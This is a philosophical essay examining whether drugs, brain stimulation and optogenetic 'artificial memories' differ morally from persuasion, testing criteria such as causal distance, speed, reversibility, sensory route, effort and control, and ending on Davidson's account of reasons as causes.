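Nord, Barrett and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of antidepressant medication and psychological treatments*, compared brain changes in 276 patients who had psychotherapy, mostly cognitive behavioural therapy, and 343 who took antidepressants, for depression, anxiety and related disorders. The changes clustered in the amygdala after medication and in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, after therapy. The team found no overlap between the two, even with a more lenient statistical threshold,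 but both clusters overlapped with the network of regions that process emotion, which the team mapped from another 216 experiments. The two treatments may therefore act on different parts of the same system.

Qiu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal-limbic circuit modulation in anxiety disorders*, found a broadly similar pattern in 27 studies of 561 patients with panic disorder, social anxiety or phobias. After therapy, activity fell in three areas of the left frontal lobe and in the right caudate nucleus. After medication, it fell only in the right uncus, a small area close to the amygdala. This evidence is much weaker. Only seven of the studies tested drugs, and the cluster in the uncus measured 256 cubic millimetres, just above the 250 required for inclusion. The team did not correct for testing many places in the brain at once, did not compare the treatments statistically, and called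 its findings exploratory.

Other researchers have found overlap between the effects of therapy and antidepressants. *Neural Correlates of Outcome of the Psychotherapy Compared to Antidepressant Therapy*, a meta-analysis with 546 patients, found that activity fell after both treatments in parts of the frontal lobes, the anterior cingulate and the right insula. After therapy, it also fell in the right amygdala, which Nord and colleagues associate with drug treatment. Nord and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned 55 people with anxiety or depression to an SSRI or cognitive behavioural therapy and found only shared changes. The trial was small, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. The pooled studies used different patients for each treatment, and typically scanned them 84 days apart for therapy and 56 days apart for antidepressants.

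Therapy and drugs both change activity in circuits that deal with emotion. The changes probably differ in part, though nobody can yet say reliably where. Knowing where they differ would not show that therapy and drugs differ in kind. Nord and colleagues point out that SSRIs and a related class of antidepressants also seem to affect different regions, though both are drugs. A perfect overlap would not show that therapy and drugs are alike either, since different processes can produce similar changes in activity.

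### An artificial memory in mice

The clearest example of this is in *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (Vetere, Tran and colleagues, 2019), which reports creating a memory in mice without the experience that would normally produce it. An earlier experiment, described in The Conversation, came close. Researchers let a mouse explore one place, and the next day they used light to reactivate the cells that had been active there while giving the mouse electric shocks somewhere else. The mouse later froze in the first place, although nothing bad had ever happened to it there. But unlike the mice in the 2019 study, it had really visited the place it came to fear and felt the shocks.

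Researchers used optogenetics, a technique that genetically alters nerve cells so that light makes them fire. The odour in the experiment was acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom. It activates several clusters of nerve endings in the part of the brain that first receives smells, including a small one called M72. Carvone, which smells of caraway, does not activate M72.

The team first trained mice by pairing the smell of acetophenone with a shock to the feet. The mice then avoided the end of a box that smelled of it. Next, the team replaced the smell with light. The mice received ten trains of light pulses at M72, each with a real shock in the last second, and they too avoided acetophenone afterwards. Finally, the team also replaced the shock, by stimulating nerve fibres that carry unpleasant signals to a region called the ventral tegmental area. These mice had neither smelled acetophenone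 nor felt a shock in training, but they avoided the real odour. When the team instead stimulated fibres that carry reward signals, the mice preferred acetophenone.

The groups in this final stage were small, with 8 to 12 mice each, but the controls were good. The memory formed only if the two kinds of stimulation happened together. In mice whose cells lacked the light-sensitive protein, shining light at the ventral tegmental area while they smelled acetophenone did not make them avoid the odour. More recently, *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* repeated part of the experiment with another cluster that responds to acetophenone. It paired the light with real food, and the mice came to prefer the odour.

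The artificial memory also worked much like a natural one, in that mice needed activity in the basolateral amygdala to act on either. Vetere and colleagues also counted the cells that had been active during recall in 18 brain regions and found a correlation of 0.77 between mice with real memories and mice with artificial ones. The dependence on the amygdala is better evidence of a shared mechanism than this correlation, which was 0.80 among mice that had received only the smell or only the light at M72 and so had no unpleasant association to recall.

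Nobody is about to do this to people, since it would take genetic modification, viral injections and several optical fibres in the brain, as Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* points out. The light supplied two signals rather than a finished memory, and the mice's brains linked them by the same sort of learning that links a real smell to a real shock, which is why the timing mattered. The mice may have smelled something and felt something unpleasant when the light came on. The "absence of experience" in the paper's title therefore means the absence of the odour and the shock, and perhaps not of all experience.

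The experiment supports the physical premise about as strongly as any could, because changing activity in the right cells was enough to produce a learned preference. But a mouse trained with real shocks and a mouse trained with light alone come to avoid cherry blossom in different ways. The first learned something true about its surroundings, and would have avoided caraway if the shocks had come with caraway. The second avoids cherry blossom because of where the researchers aimed the light, and its training involved no smell or shock. Someone who tested only the mice's behaviour, or whether it depended on the amygdala, could not tell them apart, so their similar memories are no evidence that they acquired them by similar processes. Whether this difference matters may depend on whether each process responds to reasons.

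## Distinctions by target, causal distance and speed

The word "direct" suggests simpler ways to tell a drug from a conversation than asking whether each responds to reasons. A direct intervention might be one that acts on the brain instead of the mind, has few steps between cause and effect, or works fast. The argument from physical mediation is strongest against these readings.

### Mind or brain

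Focquaert and Schermer originally distinguished direct from indirect influence by target. They wrote that talking therapy directly influences mental states and so indirectly changes the brain, while deep brain stimulation directly influences brain states and so indirectly changes the mind. They acknowledged that changing one always means changing the other, but still ranked treatments by directness, with neurofeedback in the middle. In neurofeedback, a patient watches a display of her own brain activity and repeats whatever thoughts move it the right way.

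Bublitz objects to the order of events in this picture, in which therapy changes the mind and "thus" the brain, while stimulation changes the brain first and then the mind. One could change before the other only if they were separate things, as dualists believe. When a painter turns a white cloud grey, the cloud and the pigment change together, and so do a patient's mind and brain when a therapist calms her.

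Suppose two patients think the same soothing thought, with the same effect on their brains, but only one has a neurofeedback display in front of her. On the original ranking, she is changing her brain more directly than the other patient, though they differ only in what they can see and what they are trying to do. Aims don't support the distinction either because, as Bublitz says, only people have aims, not interventions. A therapist who has read the brain-scan studies might even try to quieten a patient's amygdala by talking to her.

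Bublitz's objection led Focquaert and Schermer to fall back on a difference in process. Part of their original view still holds. Before therapy calms a patient, she has to hear a question, understand it and perhaps remember the last time she took a crowded bus. These mental events help to cause the later calm, whereas sertraline can work without her thinking about anything in particular. This contrast doesn't depend on dualism, but it concerns how the result comes about and gives no reason to say that therapy and sertraline have different targets.

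### The length of the causal chain

A direct intervention might be one with a short causal chain, as a direct flight is one without stops. Bublitz tests this idea by imagining two people who see the same psychedelic patterns for a prolonged period, one on a large screen or through virtual-reality glasses and the other by swallowing a hallucinogenic drug, leaving side effects aside. Light from the screen sets off a cascade of activity in the brain once it reaches the retina. The drug has to pass through the gut, undergo a series of chemical reactions, cross from the blood into the brain and alter the visual system there. In many respects, watching the screen seems more direct, but writers on the subject classify the drug as a direct intervention and the screen as an indirect one.

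Other measures of length don't help much. The drug also takes longer to work. Distance in space gives odd results, because virtual-reality glasses sit much closer to the eyes than a screen across the room, but nobody thinks putting them on turns an indirect influence into a direct one. The number of steps depends on how finely someone describes the process, since "the drug enters the brain" could be one step or thousands. Injecting a sedative instead of giving it as a tablet shortens the chain, but the tablet was already a direct intervention.

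Causal chain length works as a test for some direct interventions, such as an electrode in the brain, which has a short chain. But it fails for drugs, the most familiar direct interventions. Bublitz concludes that calling one intervention "more direct" than another is misleading. He would keep the word "direct" only with a technical definition based on the senses. *Why Means Matter*, a chapter on the legal side of the question, defends such a definition.

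### Speed

Speed seems more promising, because slower changes give a person more time to evaluate them. Focquaert and Schermer describe a woman who has cognitive behavioural therapy to control her anger. Over the weeks she may decide that the treatment is helping her stay out of trouble, or that it is taking away the spontaneity she values, in which case she can stop. Stimulation may give a patient less time to think. Focquaert and Schermer quote the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who writes that the changes can be so quick and profound that they seem to break off the story of a depressed person and begin the story of a happy one.

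Other cases don't fit this contrast. A woman waiting for a biopsy result can go from dread to relief as soon as a doctor says "benign". Elizabeth Shaw imagines a drug given in weekly injections over several months, each making the recipient slightly more empathetic. The recipient would have plenty of chances to reflect and withdraw. Shaw also imagines a reckless driver who hears one moving talk by a crash victim and never drives recklessly again.

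A single direct intervention can produce different changes in the same patient at very different speeds. Provenza, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation*, studied 12 people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Deep brain stimulation can change mood and energy immediately, while the obsessions and compulsions may take months to improve. Of the five patients the team followed most closely, four became more outgoing or energetic as soon as the current came on.

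Stimulation also takes effect at different speeds in different movement disorders. It relieves essential tremor, a shaking of the hands or other parts of the body, almost at once. In cervical dystonia, where the neck muscles contract involuntarily, stimulation took an average of 5.6 months to have its full effect on the 12 patients studied in *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia* (Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues, 2021).

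In their reply to Shaw, Focquaert and Schermer agree that either kind of intervention can be sudden or gradual. They doubt that many people change their moral outlook suddenly without having thought about it beforehand, and they claim only that direct interventions are more likely to cause trouble. That may be true, and it could justify extra caution with an unfamiliar treatment. But this likelihood doesn't help once the treatment's effects are known. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug takes months to work learns nothing more about its speed from hearing that it is a direct intervention.

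Sudden change is not always bad, either. Few people would worry about the autonomy of Shaw's reckless driver. Shaw adds that an instant cure for addiction might do more for a person's autonomy than a slow one, because during a slow cure she has more opportunities to quit treatment because of her addiction.

### Reversibility and breadth

Bublitz points out that deep brain stimulation can be easier to reverse than psychotherapy, although people often fear that direct interventions are permanent. A doctor can lower the voltage or turn the current off in minutes, whereas the effects of therapy build up slowly and nobody can undo them.

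Honkanen and colleagues tested what happens to dystonia when stimulation stops. With stimulation on, their patients' symptoms were on average 67% less severe than before surgery. The improvement fell to 27% within 10 to 30 minutes of switching off, and to 4% after two days. One patient got worse so abruptly that the team restarted the device within ten minutes. The study was small, and the examiner knew whether stimulation was on. It also measured muscle contractions, and the effect on these might fade at a different rate from a change of mood or character.

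A case that Focquaert and Schermer take from the medical literature comes closer to a change of mind. After surgery for Parkinson's disease, a 62-year-old man became euphoric, spent huge amounts of his savings and took out mortgages to buy several houses. He denied that anything about him had changed while the stimulation was on. When it was switched off, his movement problems returned, but he admitted that his judgement had been poor. Switching it off reversed the change, but the man had no reason to want that while the current was on. A change can therefore be easy to reverse and still leave the person unable to see why they should reverse it.

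The ethicist Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes two senses of "reversible". A change may be temporary, like a cold that clears on its own, or it may be reversible in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning that someone can control, at least to some extent, when it ends. Many effects of deep brain stimulation are reversible in this stronger sense, but the treatment as a whole is not. Inserting the electrodes can scar brain tissue, and after more than four and a half years of stimulation some patients keep part of the benefit with the current off. Honkanen's patients may show a milder version of this persistence. Their first full response took months, but they regained their usual benefit within three days of switching the stimulation back on. The earlier stimulation may have had a lasting effect, although some of the original delay may have been time spent finding the right settings.

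Pugh compares stimulation with lesioning, in which a surgeon destroys a small area of the brain. Both are direct interventions, but stimulation is much easier to reverse. Indirect influences vary just as widely. If the hospital rings back to say that it mixed up two samples, the woman's relief disappears. But Shaw observes that someone convinced by a good argument that a profitable plan is wrong may be unable to give up that conviction, however much she would like to. Reversibility is not always an advantage. A lasting cure from lesioning would spare the patient the upkeep and risks of an implanted device. Pugh therefore thinks that the case for reversibility rests more on autonomy than on well-being, since a patient with an electrode can keep deciding whether to continue.

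Breadth of effect doesn't separate the two groups any better, because both include broad and narrow effects. Stimulation can have broad effects. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* lists euphoria, gambling, excessive shopping and hypersexuality, and notes that doctors can often manage these by adjusting the stimulation. According to Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, patients with Parkinson's disease often become less fluent with words, while some patients feel they have recovered the self they had before they fell ill. Psychotherapy, a religious conversion or a year abroad can also change many things about a person. Learning a dentist's new address changes very little, and the researchers who trained mice with light gave them an aversion to a particular odour.

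Focquaert and Schermer also worried that people can't accept some effects of a direct intervention and reject others. Bublitz replies that a patient can welcome one effect and regret another, though she may be unable to have one without the other. Whether the effects can be separated depends on the particular treatment, and therapy may also have effects that can't be separated.

Speed, reversibility and breadth all affect whether someone should agree to a treatment, so a doctor should tell patients about them. But they vary so much among both direct and indirect influences that they can't explain why people call sertraline direct and therapy indirect.

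### Contact

Drugs, electrodes and scalpels touch brain cells, while conversations seem not to, since light from a screen stops at the eye and sound at the ear. Contact sorts the standard examples better than the length of the causal chain does, but some cases don't fit. In vagus nerve stimulation, which doctors use for some severe depression, an implanted device sends current to a nerve in the neck rather than to the brain. Anatomists also count the retina as part of the central nervous system, so light touches nervous tissue whenever anyone opens their eyes. It also isn't obvious why contact with a brain cell should matter morally.

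Contact between people clearly does matter, which makes it a useful comparison. In *Touching Through*, Hornett and Morgan (2026) ask how one person can touch another through clothing when their bodies never meet. If Cain shoves Abel, he can't credibly protest that he touched only Abel's jacket. In an English case, a man grabbed a woman's tracksuit by the pocket and tried to pull her towards him. His lawyer argued that he had not touched her because he had put no pressure on her body. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument and upheld his conviction for sexual assault. Hornett and Morgan hold that touching through clothes is literally touching, although they allow that touching someone's skin without consent is often a more serious offence of the same sort.

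They also show that a physical chain between two people is not enough for touch. Any two people standing on the ground are linked by such a chain, but they are not touching each other through the earth. Moving someone's body through a chain is not enough either. If Michelle lands hard on a bouncy castle and throws Ned into the air, she hasn't touched him. On Hornett and Morgan's account, Abel's jacket counts because, unlike the ground, it serves under social norms about intimacy as a boundary that controls who may touch him.

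As with Ben's bicycle, tracing the physical route doesn't show what happened, since all these cases involve a chain of contact but only some involve touching. Whether it matters what lies between two people depends on the question. A nurse's gloves don't affect whether she touched a patient, but they may affect whether she passed on an infection. Similarly, the air between a speaker and a listener is irrelevant to whether the speaker changed the listener's mind, and a manipulator who says "I only talked to him" has no better excuse than Cain. But to find out whether the listener had a chance to judge what he heard, we have to look at what happened in between.

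Hornett and Morgan reject five accounts of touching through clothing before offering their own, without concluding that Cain never touched Abel or that everyone on earth is touching everyone else. The comparison with touch has limits, because they make touch depend partly on social norms, and the difference between persuading and drugging someone may not depend on norms in the same way. But it helps show that a distinction can survive failed attempts to define it. Target fails as a criterion because it requires mind and brain to change separately. Causal length, speed, reversibility, breadth and contact fail because they put standard examples on the wrong side or put members of the same group on both sides. None of these criteria concerns whether an influence comes through the senses, how much the person contributes to the change, or whether reasons affect the result, so their failure is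 no evidence against a distinction based on those factors.

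## Distinctions by the senses and by the person's own effort

In his chapter *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz defines indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive through their external senses, and direct interventions as those that reach the brain by other routes. By this definition, speech and textbooks are indirect because people hear or see them, while sertraline and electric current are direct. Focquaert and Schermer focus instead on how much the person has to do to bring the change about.

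### The route through the senses

As Bublitz explains in his comment on Focquaert and Schermer, this definition allows no degrees of directness and doesn't depend on whether the mind or the brain is the target. It doesn't assume dualism either. Eyes and ears are parts of the body, and a physiologist could, without referring to minds, distinguish signals that travel along the optic nerve from a drug that travels through the blood.

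The definition sorts most of the standard examples correctly. Speech, evidence, lessons and surroundings affect people through the senses, and drugs, electric current, magnetic fields and surgery don't. Yoga fits less well. The Brains Blog treats it as indirect, but some of the calm it brings may come from slow breathing and tired muscles, which affect the brain through the blood and nerves inside the body.

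Under this definition, a cup of coffee can influence the mind both directly and indirectly. The caffeine is a direct intervention because it reaches the brain through the blood, but the smell and the warmth of the cup are indirect influences. Breakfast also works in both ways, and nobody objects to it, so bypassing the senses can't be enough to make an influence wrong.

Bublitz thinks the route matters because people have more control over what comes in through their senses. A listener can walk away, stop paying attention or decide that the speaker is wrong, but people cannot consciously control electrical, magnetic or chemical changes in their brains. He admits that control over what we see and hear is incomplete, since a heartbreaking story about refugees can stir emotions that the listener didn't choose. People have even less control over stimuli they never become aware of. But he suggests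 that the brain as a whole still has more control over the kinds of stimulus that evolution shaped it to process.

This last suggestion is the weakest part of his case. Bublitz himself says it rests on empirical assumptions and may have exceptions. People also evolved livers that break down poisons and a barrier that keeps many chemicals in the blood out of the brain, so the body has some control over drugs too. And if a person's visual system dampens a stimulus without the person knowing, it isn't clear that the *person* has controlled anything.

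### Subliminal images, smells, flashing lights and cochlear implants

A subliminal image appears too briefly for the viewer to notice it. On Bublitz's definition it is an indirect influence, because it enters through the eyes. Shaw, in a comment on Focquaert and Schermer, also classifies it as indirect, because it works only if the viewer unconsciously grasps some concept it conveys. Changing the level of a chemical in the brain requires no such grasp. But a viewer can't disagree with a message she doesn't know she has seen. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that people have a right against mental interference. He thinks the clearest infringements are direct interventions without consent, but that some influences through the senses can also infringe the right, including subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised prizes in computer games, which work by conditioning.

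Smells raise a similar problem. Suppose a shop releases a faint scent of lavender that relaxes its customers. Molecules from the air touch nerve cells in the nose, but the customers perceive a smell, so the influence is indirect under the definition. If the shop instead released a scentless sedative that entered the blood through the lining of the nose, the influence would be direct. Yet a customer who barely notices the lavender seems to have about as little control over its effect as over the sedative's.

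In people with photosensitive epilepsy, lights that flash at certain rates can trigger a seizure. The person sees the light, but thinking about what she sees won't prevent the seizure. Even shutting her eyes may not help, because light passes through the lids. It would be odd to group this with a lecture just because both reach her through the senses.

A stricter definition can avoid that result. Douglas quotes an earlier and more tentative version by Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, under which indirect stimuli are perceived and also "pass through the mind of the person", where psychological mechanisms process them. The flashing light then doesn't count as an indirect stimulus, because it causes the seizure by overexciting brain cells, whatever the flashes mean to the person. But this version makes subliminal images and faint scents harder to classify, since it doesn't specify how much psychological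 processing is enough.

A cochlear implant raises the opposite difficulty, because it uses electric current to do what an ear does. A microphone worn near the ear picks up sound, a processor converts it into signals, and electrodes in the cochlea stimulate the auditory nerve in place of the damaged hair cells. Suppose Maya has an implant and her friend tells her that the dentist has moved to Mill Road. Electric current is a standard means of direct intervention, yet Maya hears a sentence, understands it and can ask her friend whether he is sure. She can also take the processor off, which gives her a kind of control that other listeners lack.

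The sensible answer is that fitting the implant was a direct intervention and the conversation is an indirect influence. To give this answer, Bublitz has to count hearing through an implant as hearing. That seems right, but it means that the place where a signal enters the nervous system doesn't determine whether an influence is direct. Some implants skip the cochlea and stimulate the brainstem. In the experiment that gave mice an artificial memory, researchers also stimulated part of a sensory pathway, but there was no odour in the air for the mice to detect. If a sensor had switched on the stimulating light whenever the cherry-blossom odour was present, the mice would have had something like an artificial nose. The current in Maya's implant counts as part of a sense because its pattern follows the sounds around her.

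### Douglas's two prisons

A definition that handled all these cases would still have to mark a difference that could matter morally. Douglas doubts that it could matter morally whether an influence works through the senses. He tests this with the two prisons, where the calming spray seems worse than the soothing green paint.

A common objection to the spray is that it doesn't engage the prisoners' ability to reason. But the green paint doesn't engage it either, since it calms them automatically and gives them no reason to be calm. A class in which they read literature that inspires empathy for victims of violence would engage it.

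Another objection is that the superintendent may choose the colour of the walls but has no right to alter the chemistry of the prisoners' brains. Douglas asks why not. If the reason is that brains are part of the prisoners' bodies, the objection is about their bodies and doesn't address what happens to their minds. If the reason is that the spray changes their minds in the wrong way, the objector still has to explain what is wrong with it.

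Douglas then considers the difference he finds most promising, that the paint works through perception and the spray doesn't. Working through perception might matter because it lets the prisoners monitor what is happening to them. But the spray is visible too, and both superintendents announce their plans. Prisoners in the painted corridor can observe slightly more of the process, since they know they are seeing green, but how the colour calms them is as hidden as the chemistry of the spray.

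The paint might also be easier to resist because it works through perception. The prisoners could avoid seeing it, though only by extreme measures such as keeping their eyes shut for long periods, and they could avoid the spray by wearing gas masks. They can't look at a green wall and choose not to believe it is green, because people don't have that sort of control over what they perceive. Nor can they directly stop the subconscious process that follows. They could work up enough rage to cancel the effect, but that might work against the spray too. Douglas therefore stipulates that the two methods are equally hard to avoid or counteract, and he finds that the spray still seems worse.

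He thinks the three possible responses are all awkward. We could say that the spray does nothing seriously wrong to the prisoners' minds and is objectionable mainly because it enters their bodies. But then it should be hardly worse than the antiviral spray, which enters their bodies without affecting their minds. We could say that the paint is seriously wrong too, but this would cast suspicion on many "nudges", such as putting the healthier food in a cafeteria at eye level. Or we could insist that the spray interferes with minds in a worse way than the paint does and admit that we can't explain why.

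### A reply from control

Bublitz's emphasis on control suggests a better reply than any of these. Douglas stipulates that the prisoners have equal control in both cases. In real prisons the paint would probably be easier to avoid, since a prisoner can look down at a book but can't stop breathing. If the sensory route matters because it usually gives people more control, it should stop mattering once Douglas removes that advantage, and his example needn't count against preferring that route in general.

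A defender of control who gives this reply must accept that this spray interferes with minds no more objectionably than this paint, although it seems to. She can say that the spray seems worse because it also enters the prisoners' lungs and blood. Douglas would answer that the calming spray is then no worse than the antiviral one, which also enters the body, but that follows only if the paint is completely unobjectionable. Suppose it is mildly objectionable to calm people without their agreement by a process they can't control, and also to put a chemical into their bodies without their agreement. The paint does the first, the antiviral spray does the second, and the calming spray does both, so the calming spray is the worst of the three, as Douglas expects most people to judge.

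This answer won't persuade anyone who is certain that the paint is entirely innocent. It also implies a mild objection to nudges, though the objection is easily outweighed if the nudge does enough good. The answer's defender concedes that the sensory route has no moral importance of its own. The route could matter morally as a rough sign of how much control people have, but anyone who can measure that control directly doesn't need the sign.

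### Effort and passivity

Focquaert and Schermer call an intervention active if it achieves its aim only through the person's psychological or behavioural effort, and passive if it achieves its aim by itself. In their reply to Shaw, they say they would rather use these terms than "direct" and "indirect". They claim only that direct interventions are more likely to be passive, not that the two distinctions match.

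A patient who sits silently through cognitive behavioural therapy and never tries the exercises will probably gain little, whereas deep brain stimulation can work even when the patient is thinking about something else. Focquaert and Schermer place drugs between the two because they think drugs leave more room for reflection than stimulation does. Neurofeedback was in the middle of their original ranking by target, but it belongs closer to therapy if the criterion is effort, because the display doesn't help a patient who doesn't keep trying.

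Effort could matter morally because a patient can stop a treatment that needs her cooperation. In the discussion on The Brains Blog, Schermer says that a main reason for caution about passive interventions is that they are easier to force on people.

Bublitz tests the distinction with a film and a drug. He imagines a state that screens a film nationwide about Yezidis who escape enslavement by the Islamic State and cross to Europe in an unsafe boat. The film changes many viewers' opinions about immigration and moves some of them to help refugees. It is a typical indirect influence and resembles moral education, but watching it takes hardly any effort. He also imagines people who take LSD and come to feel more at peace with themselves and others. During the experience they may watch for changes in themselves, play with their altered senses and wonder about questions that now look different.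 All this takes conscious activity, which seems to alter the drug's effects. If activity means conscious effort, the people who take LSD may be more active than those who watch the film.

A defender could reply that the distinction depends on whether the effort is necessary. LSD produces its visions whatever the person does. But a lasting change in how she treats other people may depend on how she interprets the visions, so the drug could be passive for one effect and active for another. The same is true of the film, which makes a viewer sad without any effort from her but may change her opinions only if she thinks about it afterwards.

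In their published reply, Focquaert and Schermer put more weight on reflection than on effort. They accept that people can reflect on what a drug or an electric current has done to them, and claim only that such reflection is more likely to suffer when a change is abrupt or hidden. Bublitz had already pointed out that reflecting on a change is different from being active in bringing it about. A patient can think carefully about an improvement that took her no effort. So Focquaert and Schermer may be right that reflection is important, but this doesn't support the idea that effort is what matters.

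Shaw's objections also rely on examples of indirect influences that leave the person passive. Hypnosis or subliminal messages might make someone less impulsive without her consent and without giving her any good reason to change. Focquaert and Schermer agree, and count subliminal messages as completely passive and hypnosis as fairly passive. This is consistent, because they never claimed that every indirect influence is active. But their distinction between active and passive influences doesn't explain why people group hypnosis and subliminal messages with conversation instead of with drugs.

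Another of Shaw's examples is harder for them. Someone deceives a weak-willed woman into thinking she has taken a pill that strengthens self-control. Believing this, she exerts more self-control and behaves better. The change depends on her own effort, so it looks active, yet the deception fails to respect her autonomy.

Focquaert and Schermer could answer by requiring people to know what they are taking part in, a condition they accept in their reply to Gaus. Gaus argues that the power to stop an intervention protects a person only if she knows it is happening. But if active interventions require that knowledge, much of traditional moral education is passive, since children who learn from a role model rarely know that anyone is trying to improve them. Focquaert and Schermer respond that developing skill in moral reasoning requires awareness and attention. That is plausible for a class that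 debates moral dilemmas, but less so for a boy who becomes generous by growing up around a generous aunt, and his case seems closer to Gaus's examples.

Gaus also questions whether it helps that a person in therapy can decide at each stage whether to go on. By the later stages, the treatment may already have changed the values she uses to decide. Someone who agrees to the whole course in advance at least makes that choice before the treatment has affected her mind.

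In response to Shaw's point about an instant cure for addiction, Focquaert and Schermer distinguish autonomy as the right to make choices about one's own life, whatever one's reasons, from autonomy as the ability to live by one's own convictions and plans. Curing an addict against her will might strengthen that ability while violating the right. They allow exceptions when the person has agreed beforehand, as when a psychiatric patient, while well, arranges to receive treatment that he may refuse during a psychosis.

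The distinction between active and passive interventions doesn't depend on dualism, since making an effort can be a process in the brain. It could also matter morally, because effort often gives people a chance to refuse or reconsider. But it sorts the standard examples less well than a distinction based on the senses does. A film, a soothing room and a sudden piece of good news all change people through their surroundings or speech, and none requires much effort.

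Surveys can't easily show which difference people care about. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) found that members of the public were significantly more troubled by moral enhancement with drugs than without them. This supports the claim that people care about the means used. But drugs usually differ from other methods in how they reach the brain, how much effort they require and how much control they leave the person, so any of these differences could explain the result.

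### The patient who sets the stimulator

Bublitz thinks that the sensory route and the person's effort both matter because they tend to go with control. Anything that needs a person's effort is almost by definition something she can control. But in his comment on Focquaert and Schermer, he argues that she can also have control without effort. Suppose a patient with deep brain stimulation adjusts the settings herself. The current acts on her brain while she remains passive, yet Bublitz thinks this doesn't undermine her autonomy. It may even give her more control over her mind, by letting her change a mood that she couldn't change by trying. He sees a problem with control only when other people operate the device without her consent.

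Shaw makes a similar point about other people. A woman's hormone levels might fall naturally and make her less drawn to risk. She didn't consent to this and may not notice it, but she is no less autonomous than before. But if someone else deliberately lowered her hormone levels to manipulate her behaviour, that person would fail to respect her autonomy, even though the physical change could be the same.

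Letting the patient hold the controls is not always enough. If the man with Parkinson's disease who bought several houses had set his own stimulator, he would have relied on judgement that the device had impaired. Focquaert and Schermer avoid this problem by understanding control broadly, to include acting voluntarily and endorsing possible changes of identity both before and after they happen. They also agree to consider treating active participation as one aspect of control.

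Some newer stimulators use algorithms to adjust the level of stimulation automatically, which makes it harder to say who is in control. In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues worry that these devices may take the patient "out of the loop" in areas where people normally exercise conscious control. *Closed-loop neurotechnologies, agency and mental interference* asks whether such a device could violate its user's rights when artificial intelligence runs it, and suggests that it arguably could only if it were a moral agent distinct from the user. Even if no right is at stake, the patient may have lost control, depending largely on which settings she can change. A person can control her heating through a thermostat without touching the boiler, but not if the installer chose the temperature and locked the box.

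Control can't distinguish direct from indirect influence, because it misclassifies standard examples. A patient who sets her own stimulator has a good deal of control over a direct intervention, and Douglas's prisoners have very little control over the indirect effect of their surroundings. Control clearly could matter morally, though, and appealing to it doesn't presuppose dualism.

"Control" over an influence covers two powers. The first is the power to decide whether the influence takes place. A patient who chooses to take sertraline has this power, and a prisoner whom guards march into a lecture doesn't. The second is the power to decide whether to go along with the influence once it has arrived. The prisoner can listen to the whole lecture and conclude that it is nonsense. The patient can stop taking sertraline, but she can't block a dose she has already swallowed by judging it unconvincing.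 This second power comes closer to separating conversation from drugs, although people don't have it over green walls or subliminal images either. To exercise it, the prisoner has to judge whether the lecturer has given him good reasons, and that judgement has to affect what he ends up believing.

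## Whether reasons can be causes in a physical brain

The prisoner's judgement of the lecture can affect his beliefs only if judging a reason to be good can cause something to happen in his brain, but neurons seem to account for everything that happens there. When a juror says that the evidence convinced her, a physiologist could in principle explain every movement of her lips by tracing impulses from her ears to her mouth, without mentioning evidence. Humbach (2019), in *Do Criminal Minds Cause Crime?*, holds that the neural explanation of behaviour is complete without intentions, and that mental states very probably cause nothing. If so, "the evidence convinced her" only redescribes neurons acting on other neurons, and persuading her seems to be an indirect way of physically pushing her.

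Yet people's behaviour often depends on what words mean rather than how they sound. Marta, who speaks English and Spanish, is about to drive across a river to work. If her neighbour calls out "The bridge is closed", she takes the longer route through town. If he calls out "El puente está cerrado", she does the same, though the two warnings sound almost nothing alike. If he calls out "The fridge is closed", she is puzzled and heads for the bridge, though that sentence differs from the English warning by only one consonant.

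This doesn't refute Humbach, since each sentence reaches Marta as sound, and some chain of neural events leads from her ear to the steering wheel. But anyone who thinks that meaning has no causal role has to explain why such different sounds lead her to steer the same way.

### Davidson's case for reasons as causes

In the early 1960s many philosophers denied that reasons cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. On the view common at the time, his decision explained his kneeling but did not cause it. Davidson overturned that consensus with a 1963 paper, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

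Davidson takes a reason for acting to combine an attitude in favour of some kind of action with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. For example, Marta wants to get to work and believes that the longer route will take her there. But people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being why they did it. Suppose the longer route also passes a bakery that Marta likes. Both reasons make her turn sensible, but perhaps she turned only because she wanted to get to work. Davidson argues that this "because" naturally means that one reason caused the turn and the other did not. Opponents who reject that reading need to offer another, and he doesn't think they have one.

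Beliefs raise the same issue. A juror may hear excellent evidence that the defendant is innocent, yet believe it because she likes his face. If reasons were never causes, it would be hard to say how she differs from a juror whom the evidence convinced. This is a problem for anyone who denies that reasons are causes in order to protect them from neuroscience.

A common objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects reasons with actions. Davidson replies that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may have caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on page 5. The relevant law would describe the two events in quite different terms. Similarly, Marta's belief could cause her turn even if the only strict law that applies describes both in the language of chemistry. "The evidence convinced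 her" may therefore redescribe neural events and still name a real cause.

### Deviant causal chains

A reason can also cause an action in the wrong way. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he never chose to. The causal chain can also take an unintended course outside the body. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

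Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way" for someone to act on them, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Requiring the climber's thoughts to make him *want* to loosen his grip doesn't help, because that new desire might unnerve him too.

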